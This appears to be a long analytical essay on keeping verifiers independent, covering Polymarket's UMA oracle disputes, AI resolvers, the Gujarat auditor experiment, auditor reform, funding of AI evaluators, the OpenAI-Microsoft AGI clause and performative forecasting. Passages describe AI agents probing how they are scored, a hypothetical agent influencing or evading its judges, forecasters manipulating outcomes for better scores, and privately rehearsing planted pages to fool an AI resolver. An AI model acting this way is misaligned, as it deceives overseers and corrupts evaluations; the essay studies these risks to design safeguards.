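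The perfect match between bets and votes is also weaker evidence of self-interested voting than it seems. A person who sincerely believes the answer is no will bet on "No" and vote for it. Someone who changes their mind during the debate can sell one side and buy the other, so that their bet matches their vote again. Separating conviction from self-interest would require knowing when each voter bought, and how people with the same information but no bet voted.

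### A minerals deal that had not happened

The ruling that most damaged UMA's reputation came in March 2025. A Polymarket contract asked whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's minerals deal before April, and about $7 million had changed hands on it. UMA voters settled it as "Yes" days before the deadline, although there was no agreement. The two governments didn't sign one until April 30.

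In *Polymarket’s $7M Ukraine Mineral Deal Debacle Traced to Oracle Whale*, Jakobson attributes the result to one very large token holder. Critics pointed to a holder who had cast about five million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. That share isn't enough to win alone, but opponents then need two-thirds of the remaining votes to defeat it, and anyone who anticipates how the holder will vote has a financial reason to vote the same way.

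Other traders thought the vote was careless. They said the same large holders voted in every dispute and mostly didn't bet on Polymarket. According to these traders, the holders wanted their voting rewards, expected "Yes" to win, and overlooked or ignored Polymarket's clarification that the conditions hadn't been met.

A large block of votes is consistent with both capture and carelessness. Capture also requires a motive, such as a winning position held by whoever cast the votes, and the size of the vote isn't evidence of one. Carelessness seems the safer reading because the reward scheme alone could explain it. That is hardly comforting, since voters who want only to match one another can be led by someone with a further aim. Polymarket agreed that the ruling contradicted its clarification but refused refunds. In another case, Devor reports, it did refund traders after saying publicly that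 UMA had got the answer wrong, so bettors couldn't be sure which kind of mistake the company would refund.

### From open proposals to trusted operators

The first reform, proposed by Poettcker (2025) in *UMIP-189*, was a "managed" version of UMA's contract that lets Polymarket set the size of the bond, the length of the challenge window and the list of people allowed to propose outcomes. UMA's token holders passed it on August 6, 2025. According to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025), the first list had 37 addresses, belonging to employees of Polymarket and Risk Labs and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95 percent accuracy. Anyone could still challenge a proposed outcome.

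This reform was mainly meant to stop inexperienced proposers from submitting answers too early. Their early answers had lost them their bonds and delayed payouts by up to four days. PolymarketGuide's *Securing the Oracle* traces the idea to an incident in which two proposers lost a combined $32,250. Critics called the change a step toward centralization and argued that clearer market rules would do more good. The reform placed no new restrictions on voters. UMA held 354 votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year before, but trading had also grown enormously, so the increase isn't evidence that the list failed.

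More power has since moved to people who must simply be trusted. In June 2026 a contract with over $60 million in trading went to a vote over whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, had sold any by May 31. A filing on June 1 disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31. "Yes" bettors argued that the date of the sale counted, but Polymarket posted a bulletin saying that confirmation after the deadline didn't qualify. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) notes that Polymarket could not override the voters, though "Yes" was trading at 12 cents. The sale was no longer in question, so the voters had to decide whether the rule covered the sale itself or its public confirmation. The rule should have made this clear before betting opened.

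A month later, the security firm OpenZeppelin examined the software that connects UMA to Polymarket's second-generation contracts. Its *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) describes a design in which an unchallenged proposal no longer takes effect by itself and only an approved "resolver" can finalize an answer. Polymarket's administrator or an arbitrator can also resolve a market directly. If a dispute triggers a new round, the market follows the latest round, and the vote on the earlier one decides only who gets the bonds.

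The auditors found no critical or severe flaws. They assumed that all the approved operators were honest and competent, and excluded any problem that required an operator to misbehave. This is normal for a software audit, but those operators are the people a bettor worried about capture would distrust. The design gives Polymarket a way to correct another ruling like the one on minerals. It also brings the platform closer to Kalshi's arrangement, in which a company is responsible for the verdict, although token holders still have a role in Polymarket's process.

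In December 2026, a Polymarket contract about the wallets of Bitcoin's inventor went to final review after two challenged proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026). In *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, Vigna (2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth can be manipulated.

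### "Morons with no conflict of interest"

A voter known as Scout has openly defended people judging markets they have bet on. He sat on the committee of UMA.rocks, a group that voted on behalf of people who pooled their tokens and accounted for about 8 percent of votes in recent disputes. The group removed him over allegations of manipulation, which he denied, though he admitted that he regularly voted on markets in which he had bets. Chepkova quotes him as saying the choice is between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest." He said voters without a bet spend five minutes at most on research.

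He has a point about effort. If carelessness explains the minerals ruling, voters with nothing at stake on Polymarket made the most notorious mistake in UMA's history. A trader with $50,000 on a question will have read the rule several times and will know about any recent press release that complicates the answer.

But the same trader has a reason to ignore the press release when it's time to vote. Courts deal with this by letting the parties argue and having somebody else decide. UMA already lets bettors on both sides argue in its Discord debate, where they can share everything they know. Scout's argument justifies hearing from them there, but it doesn't justify letting them vote.

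The five minutes may have more to do with pay than with disinterest. In June 2026 *UMA Emissions Reduction #3* proposed cutting the new tokens that UMA issues to voters from 0.130 to 0.095 per second. At the higher rate, voters receive about 4.1 million tokens a year, worth about $2.1 million at the price of 51 cents that Devor gives. Bloomberg counted nearly 2,000 disputed Polymarket contracts over a year, so all the voters together earn roughly $1,000 per dispute. Most of that goes to the largest token holders, regardless of how much they read. One voter replied that voting was a time-consuming daily task and that the reward hardly mattered while the tokens were losing two thirds of their value in a year.

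Scout's dilemma goes away if someone pays a person without a bet to spend an afternoon on the question. Kalshi and Metaculus both employ people who can do this, and a competent researcher costs less than $1,000 for an afternoon. Scout, who is a bettor, claims that bettors judge better, but this remains a guess until someone tests it. A fair test would take disputes whose answers later became clear and compare the judgments of voters who had bets, voters who had none, and paid researchers who had none. The voting records are public, so the first two groups would be easy to score.

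The fall in the token's price also weakens UMA. A vote by stake is supposed to be safe because buying enough tokens to control it would cost more than an attacker could win. In May 2026 all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million, and each token was worth 98 percent less than at the 2021 peak. Half of them would have cost about $23 million. Buying that many would push the price up, and a blatant theft would probably make them worthless afterward. But many holders never vote, so an attacker needs fewer than half. The amount anyone could win is far smaller than the amount traded, but with $1 billion traded on disputed contracts in a single month, the cost of an attack no longer looks much higher than the possible winnings.

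### What American regulators require

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates event contracts in the United States. An exchange that offers them to the public must register with the CFTC and may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation." The exchange is the first to judge whether a contract meets this standard. Guidance from March 2026 calls exchanges the front-line regulators, according to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*. *Game Plan or Game Changer*, by the law firm Katten, adds that exchanges must also monitor trading in real time.

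The standard applies to a contract as a whole, and a contract with an honest source but a judge who can be bought is surely easy to manipulate. An exchange would have trouble defending a vote by anonymous people who may hold the contract, and Polymarket hasn't tried. Regulators fined it $1.4 million in 2022 for offering unregistered contracts, and it returned to the American market in late 2025 by buying a licensed exchange, as Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* recounts. On the American platform, its own staff check whether the criteria have been met, according to PolymarketGuide's *What is an Oracle?* The international platform, where most trading happens, kept the vote.

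In June 2026 the CFTC proposed new rules on which contracts it may ban as contrary to the public interest. The proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), would have the agency ask in turn whether something is an event contract of the relevant kind, whether it involves a listed activity (unlawful acts, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming), and whether it is contrary to the public interest. Two of the proposal's factors bear on resolvers: the threat a contract poses to market integrity and whether the exchange can administer it. The public had until July 27 to comment.

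The proposal would leave the manipulation standard in place. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026), it applies only to contracts that already meet the other requirements. It bans no whole category outright, but the CFTC named some contracts it would probably reject, including the three kinds in the headline of the Washington Examiner's *War, high school football, and refs* (2026). Contracts about referees deserve the suspicion, because one person's call can settle them.

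### Software that reads the news

A program holds no bets, so it might seem to avoid the conflict of interest in a token vote, where voters can bet on the outcome they decide. Some markets, such as Polymarket's Bitcoin price contracts, already settle without human judgment. Hyperliquid, a rival platform, goes further. Since May 2026, the computers that run its network have settled each contract using automated newsfeed software and a source named in advance, with no fallback vote.

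AI models can also resolve questions that can't be settled from a single data feed. In January 2026 FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, reported that its system had generated 1,499 questions about real events and later resolved them by researching the web. The company estimated that about 95 percent of the resolutions were correct. That would leave around 75 wrong, which is tolerable for comparing forecasters as long as the errors don't favor one of them. This method is also much cheaper than any panel for producing thousands of training questions.

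The figure doesn't show how well such a resolver would do when people have bet on the outcome, because nobody was trying to fool this one. FutureSearch's system had also written the questions, and could be expected to write ones with findable answers. A bettor trying to exploit the resolver will search thousands of contracts for the one with the vaguest wording or the weakest source.

Average accuracy can also hide errors in the cases that matter most. Only 0.21 percent of Polymarket's markets reached a vote in a year. A program that got all of those wrong and every other market right would be 99.79 percent accurate but would pay the wrong bettors in every serious dispute.

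An AI resolver has a weakness that a human one lacks, because an attacker who can get the same model, or a similar one, can practice in private. Suppose one wording in a hundred of a planted web page would fool the program. An attacker who privately tried 300 wordings would have a 95 percent chance of finding one that worked, and would then publish only that one. Fabian's correspondents had only one reporter to work on, and he grew more suspicious with every message, whereas the program would receive only the published page and have no memory of the failed attempts.

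Whoever runs the program can still have a stake in the outcome. They choose the model, the instructions and the list of trusted sites, and a small change to any of these could change the answer to a close question. A platform could reduce this risk by publishing the instructions before trading starts, but that would also help attackers build a more accurate copy to practice on.

A more informative test would be to pay outsiders to make the resolver give wrong answers to questions whose true answers are known. The outsiders could publish pages and forge documents on a sealed copy of the web, and the testers would record how much each success cost. If it took $200 to reverse a verdict, a platform could safely let the resolver settle a $50 bet but not a $60 million one. The council could run the same test on any AI model that reads the flood agent's reports, but the attacker should be an AI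 system with a year to write those reports.

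## What keeps an auditor honest when the audited party pays?

If the platform pays the outsiders who try to fool an AI resolver, they may test the resolver less rigorously in the hope of more work. Company auditors have the same conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. The flood agent could also create this conflict by choosing and paying the engineer who certifies its pumps, unless the council forbids it.

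### 473 plants in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the study normally chose a private audit firm and paid it to measure pollutants in their wastewater and chimney gases. The regulator could ban dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

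Hardly anyone trusted the audit reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For 233 of them, the researchers changed the terms:

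- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks.

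The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end, the colleges also took readings at some of these plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors cheated by reporting plants over the legal limit as just within it. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, they reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but only 19 percent of repeat checks fell in that range, and 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new terms cut such false readings by about 80 percent but didn't end the cheating, since auditors still reported suspiciously many plants as just within the particle limit.

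The plants with the new terms also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. That difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 percent of readings shrinks it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the others had less to fear from an honest report. Likewise, an honest engineer would be no use to the flood council if the agent faced no penalty for a failed pump test.

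### Which change did the work?

The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment cannot isolate how much each one reduced false reports. They argue that the changes depended on one another. Without repeat checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable even with the checks.

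Some evidence bears on two of the parts separately. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, the pollution they reported for plants on the new terms jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. This wasn't a randomized comparison, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. The evidence on repeat checks is weaker. Audit firms became more accurate at plants on the old terms if one of their readings at such a plant had recently been checked, presumably because they realized that checks could happen there too.

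In the second year of the experiment, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution under the new system than under the old one. The improvement therefore didn't come from better auditors volunteering for the new system, or simply from auditors having more money.

Repeat checks are powerful because an auditor's chance of facing one rises with each invented reading. If each reading has an independent 20 percent chance of being checked, an auditor who invents ten has an 89 percent chance of facing at least one check. This works only while the checkers stay honest, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

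### Auditors who believe themselves

An auditor in Gujarat who skipped a measurement knew it, but *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) is about professionals who don't realize how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Moore and colleagues call this process "moral seduction." Suppose an accountant has to estimate what share of the money owed to a client will never be paid, and anything from 2 to 6 percent is defensible. An accountant who likes the client and wants to keep it will find the arguments for 2 percent more convincing. A year later, the accountant has another reason to defend the low estimate, because raising it would mean admitting a mistake.

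An experiment supports the idea that such people believe what they say. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that affiliation with an interested party shifted people's private judgments as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Penalties for lying won't deter someone who thinks they are telling the truth. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman told the US Securities and Exchange Commission to eliminate the conflicts instead of pursuing better training or stronger sanctions.

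The Gujarat evidence suggests that this view is too pessimistic about incentives, at least for measurements. A second person can check a chimney reading within days, while nobody can check an estimate of unpaid bills until the bills are years old. The flood program involves both kinds of judgment. An engineer can retest a pump, but a panelist judging whether the city is "ready" could easily be too generous in good faith.

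The accounting researcher Mark Nelson replied to Moore and colleagues that people should trust the profession and collect more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues answered in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. The Gujarat experiment later provided some of the missing data, and its results supported reform, though it studied a different kind of audit.

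A milder remedy is to disclose the conflict and let readers adjust for it. Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with jars of coins. One person saw a jar briefly from a distance and guessed its value with advice from someone who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high recommended higher values, and they exaggerated more when the guesser knew about their incentive. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough, so disclosure left them worse off.

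Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate because they feel the warning frees them to, or because they expect readers to discount their advice. Readers don't know how much to discount it. If an engineer paid by the agent rates the pumps at 85 out of 100, a panelist who knows about the payment still can't tell whether an independent engineer would have given them 80 or 60.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

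The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which left companies paying their own auditors but added several safeguards.

The first safeguard is a ban on side services, such as keeping a client's books or designing its financial software. The ban makes each client less valuable to the auditor, but the evidence that side services had corrupted audits is mixed. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors who earned more from side services were no less likely to warn that a struggling client might fail. But such warnings are rare and conspicuous, so the study could have missed a bias in smaller judgments.

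The act also requires the partners who lead and review an audit to step aside after five years. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) found no evidence that audits get worse the longer a partner stays, and little benefit from a new partner's fresh look. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to have to change audit firms as well, but Congress did not require it. In Italy, which did, *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found lower-quality audited earnings in the first three years after a change of firm, when the new auditor was still learning the business. Even with rotation, the client still chooses the next auditor, and Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent widespread false reporting.

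The third safeguard takes the choice of auditor away from managers. An audit committee of independent directors now has to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (Klein, 2002) found fewer signs of manipulated earnings at companies with more independent committees. But honest companies may be more willing to appoint independent directors. The auditor's fee also still comes from the company.

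The evidence for outside inspection is stronger. The act created a board that inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Some foreign governments kept its inspectors out. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that foreign auditors open to inspection issued more warnings about failing clients and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls than auditors in those countries. The result fits what the repeat checks in Gujarat suggest.

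Inspections are less useful when auditors know which audits inspectors will examine. The audit firm KPMG hired people from the inspection board, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and improved its paperwork for them before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training exams.

Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argue that the act doesn't address unconscious bias at all, according to a summary on Management And Accounting Web. They also doubt that stricter accounting standards would help, because very little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgment.

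### Who pays the people who test AI?

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their most advanced agents, avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no funding from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations, including money from the UK's AI Security Institute, and refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. But those companies give it access to their models and large amounts of free use, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* lists companies' willingness to grant access among the factors that determine how much auditing METR can do. A company can therefore still limit METR's work by declining an evaluation.

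METR says its relationships with companies have affected its work. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it let participants leave the exercise silently, contested only some redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Each of these choices is easy to defend, but so was 2 percent in the accountant's estimate. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for the disclosure, but readers can't tell from it how different the report would have been if METR had not needed the companies' cooperation.

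Taxpayers fund the government institutes that test AI in Britain and the United States, so the companies being tested don't control the institutes' funding. But the institutes' access to models has depended largely on agreements with developers. A 2026 US plan would make testing by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mandatory before a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out, however, that CAISI couldn't block a release and that developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. An understaffed tester would then be about as good for a developer as a lenient one. The paper also suggests that, with only about five leading laboratories to assess, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

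Sometimes the developer pays for the test itself. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The same day, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. A dispute broke out in January 2025 because some of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known about the funding, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them. It also said a contract had kept it from disclosing the funding earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder for transparency.

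No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Epoch AI measured the released version of o3 at about 10 percent that April, but that version differed from the one OpenAI had tested and probably used less computation. The access was more worrying than the payment, because funding doesn't change whether a mathematics answer is correct, but a high score means little if the model has already seen the answers. Epoch AI's *Our funding* now lists large gifts from foundations, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

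### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Several proposals in 2026 would make outside evaluation of AI companies a legal duty. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that every leading developer hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would prevent "evaluator shopping." The assignment system closely resembles random assignment in Gujarat. But the developer would still have to hire the evaluator, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on financial ties unless the fee comes from a common pool.

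Competitors could also test each other. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies' deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage. A competitor doesn't depend on the developer for income and has a reason to look for faults. It also has a reason to exaggerate them, or to be lenient if the developer will test the competitor's models next.

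Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. In September 2026, he conceded that although Anthropic's risk reports are long, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). That month, the company promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). By November it had begun working with them, and Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

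An evaluator who can read internal messages is much harder to mislead by omission than one who receives a finished report. But the research on moral seduction gives reason to worry that an evaluator who works alongside the staff for a year may come to share their view of which risks are serious. Legislation could help by letting someone other than the company choose, pay and remove the evaluators. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also withdraw their access later.

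### A contract that waited for AGI

Since 2019, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In October 2025, the two companies agreed that if OpenAI declared it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim.

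According to OpenAI (2025), the company would share revenue with Microsoft until the expert panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. This gave OpenAI a reason to want the panel to verify AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want it to refuse. Only OpenAI could start the verification process. The announcement did not specify who would choose or pay the experts, or what test they would apply.

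Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recalls a report that an earlier agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's first investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could assess that better than the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it is a strange measure of general intelligence. It would also have required a forecast, since a system may be capable of earning money it hasn't earned yet.

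The panel apparently never ruled on anything. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and process were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement so that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, subject to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's license runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention the panel, and Willison infers that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

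The companies guarded against a disputed verdict by using dates and a cap instead. That works for dividing revenue, but the flood council can't do the same, because an agent rewarded regardless of its work would have no reason to clear the drains.

### Independent of the company, or of the system?

The AGI panel needed independence from two companies. The flood panel also needs independence from the AI system it is judging, and independence from a company doesn't guarantee independence from its AI, or the reverse. OpenAI's managers may be able to influence a tester on its payroll even if its models can't. A government examiner whom no company can fire may still believe a misleading report that a model wrote. The system's goals may also differ from its developer's. The OpenAI agents that METR investigated were mainly trying to learn how a program was scoring them, which OpenAI hadn't asked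 them to do.

Most of the safeguards were designed for people who influence judges with money, jobs or access. Some also work against an AI system, but the second column below is mostly inference because nobody has repeated the Gujarat experiment with an AI agent in place of the plants.

| Safeguard | Against the company | Against the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of judges | Stops it from choosing a lenient one | Stops the system from choosing too, but one persuasive report may work on every judge |
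| Pay from a central pool | Removes the reward for leniency | Helps if the system controls a budget, but flattery is free |
| Unannounced repeat checks | Well supported as part of a package | Strong if checkers measure the pumps themselves, weak if they reread the system's records |
| Pay for accuracy | Promising for measurements | Gives judges a reason to resist being fooled, but doesn't show them how |
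| Ban on side services | Mixed evidence | Suggests that judges shouldn't rely on the same model as an assistant |
| Rotation | Little evidence of benefit | Could help more, by making what the system has learned about a judge useless |
| Disclosure | Weak | Weak, because judges don't know how much to discount |
| Evaluators inside the company | Makes omissions harder | Gives the system more contact with its judges |

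Rotating judges might work better against an AI system than rotating auditors does in accounting. A new auditor has to spend time learning the client's business, and the client learns little about an auditor that it can use. Replacing the flood panel late in the year would make most of what the agent had learned about its judges useless, unless it had found a tactic that works on nearly everyone.

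Moral seduction requires only affiliation, not payment. Panelists who have worked with a helpful agent all year could come to feel they are on its side, and paying them for accuracy might not correct this.

An evaluator can also lose both kinds of independence at once. If it used its free access to a company's model to read the records of that company's agents, the company would be supplying its tools, and its judgment would rely partly on a model related to the system being evaluated.

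The flood council could copy much of the Gujarat design. It could draw an engineer by lot, pay the fee itself, and have a second engineer retest one pump in five without notice. It would also need to keep the list of pumps for retesting out of every calendar, inbox and database that the agent can read. Otherwise the agent could do what KPMG did and prepare only those pumps.

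## Can a scoring rule remove the incentive to influence the outcome?

Safeguards from auditing, such as random assignment and repeat checks, protect the person who gives the verdict. A designer can also change the formula that turns the verdict into a reward. Researchers have taken this approach furthest in forecasting, where the system only states probabilities.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

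The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a penalty, so lower is better. A forecast of 80 percent costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the square of the forecaster's error. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, from zero for a certainty to 0.25 for a coin toss. If the forecast has no effect on q, the forecaster can't change the second term and does best by reporting q. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honesty gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave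 to what happened, is also strictly proper.

### A forecast that helps itself come true

A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road is no longer the fastest. In another example, a model predicts which students will not graduate so that schools can give them extra help, and that help makes the forecasts wrong.

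Suppose a forecast probability p of a fuel shortage prompts drivers to fill their tanks, so that the shortage happens with probability 0.2 + 0.7p. A self-consistent forecast is one that is still right after people react to it. Here that means p = 0.2 + 0.7p, so p = 2/3.

| Forecast | Chance of a shortage | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
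| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.005 | 0.141 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

The forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing that a shortage is certain. This is false, since the chance is still only 90 percent after the announcement, and it makes a shortage much more likely than the honest forecast would have. Even a forecast of zero scores better than the honest one. A small exaggeration also improves the score, because raising the forecast from 66.7 to 70 percent adds 0.0001 to the squared error but reduces the unpredictability by about 0.008.

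Other scoring rules have the same problem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that, for any strictly proper rule, forecasts can influence events so that the only self-consistent forecast does not have the best expected score. They also show that if the influence is smooth and its exact form is random, a forecast between 0 and 1 is almost never both self-consistent and the one with the best expected score. In their simulations with a rule equivalent to the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common.

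For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a designer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a rule that makes the error as small as desired. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can do this. Even for yes-or-no questions, the cure can be worse than the disease. One rule that follows from their bound pays

e^(Kp) · (1/K + y − p)

where y is the outcome and the designer chooses K. With K = 100, the best forecast of the fuel shortage is 69 percent, and the true chance is then 68.3 percent. But a correct forecast of 90 percent pays, on average, more than 10³⁴ times as much as a correct forecast of 10 percent. A forecaster with any other means of causing a shortage, such as placing a large order for fuel, would have an enormous incentive to use it.

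Sometimes several forecasts are self-consistent. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers' reactions would make a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent correct. Under the example's formula for those reactions, the AI gets its best expected Brier score by forecasting a run with 100 percent probability. The run then has a chance of about 95 percent, and the expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the 10 percent forecast, which would probably have avoided a run.

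Accuracy alone is a poor goal for forecasts that can influence the outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learner can always find calibrated forecasts, however people react to them. Calibrated means that events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. This result counters the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible. But the paper also shows that perfectly calibrated forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

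Training on past events gives a forecaster no direct reason to manipulate outcomes, since no forecast can change the past. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways manipulation could still arise. A model may search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers may keep whichever models score best on live questions. Or a model trained on history may keep pursuing good scores when it has evidence that people are listening to its forecasts.

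*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of rules that deters manipulation in yes-or-no forecasts. But relying on audits requires independent auditors. Three other proposals change which forecasts count, what they are compared with, or which part of the penalty applies to the forecaster.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody read

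Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle," a question-answering system that earns reward only for answers that nobody sees. After the oracle answers, a random draw occasionally triggers an "erasure." The answer then stays hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome, and the oracle gets a score from a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero, its episode ends, and only then do people read the answer. Its reward is

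I · S(forecast, outcome)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. An answer that people read can't earn anything, and an answer that earns something can't influence them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same thing with a diagram in which no arrow leads from the actual world to the oracle's reward. The reward is uninfluenceable, as with the envelope whose contents depend on a world without the agent.

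The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody heard its forecast. Suppose a fuel shortage has a 20 percent chance if no forecast is published, but a 34 percent chance once drivers read a forecast of 20 percent. The oracle still forecasts 20 percent. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, a company made its normal profit. When people saw it, the company made 70 percent of its normal profit plus 60 percent of the forecast profit. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but a company with a normal profit of 6 would make 7.8 once investors had read the forecast of 6. A self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5.

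This mistake is useful for warnings, because someone who asks about a risk wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, and hopes to prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning. No real answer has to be discarded, but the accuracy of the forecasts depends on how well that model represents a world without them.

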